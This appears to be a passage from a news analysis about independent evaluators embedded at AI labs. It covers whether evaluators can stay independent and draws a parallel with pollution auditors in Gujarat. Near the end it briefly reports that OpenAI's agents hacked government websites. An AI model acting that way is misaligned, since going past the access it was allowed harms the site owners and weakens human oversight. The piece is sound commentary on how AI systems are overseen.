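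Stosz, who complained that the companies were choosing their own auditors, told the L.A. Times that many evaluators would like to work inside the laboratories, but that it is "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means". He asked whether they could investigate thoroughly and still keep their independence and credibility. Even members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which he chairs and which is drafting good practice for the field, have questions about what Amodei and Altman want. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute, added that AI, unlike restaurants or aviation, has no universal standards for testing safety. Without a standard, an evaluator who finds something alarming cannot show that the company has exceeded an agreed limit.

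Stosz has good reason to care who picks the evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with 473 of these plants in 2013. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. In AI, even an evaluator who isn't corrupt has a reason to describe a doubtful result gently if she hopes to still be working inside Anthropic next year.

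The September pledges leave the companies in the position of the factories. An evaluator would be more credible if someone other than the company appointed her, the company couldn't dismiss her for an unwelcome finding, and she could publish without its approval, except for details that would help criminals or competitors. The law on resident evaluators that Amodei requested in November could include all of these conditions, but it could also let the companies choose the evaluators. Outsiders who don't work on site will still be useful. Transluce, the evaluation laboratory where Stosz works, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

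An independent evaluator inside Anthropic could establish how much of its research Claude does and whether its safeguards held last month. She could not determine whether Hubinger's 10% estimate is correct. But he also said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and she could check whether that is still true.
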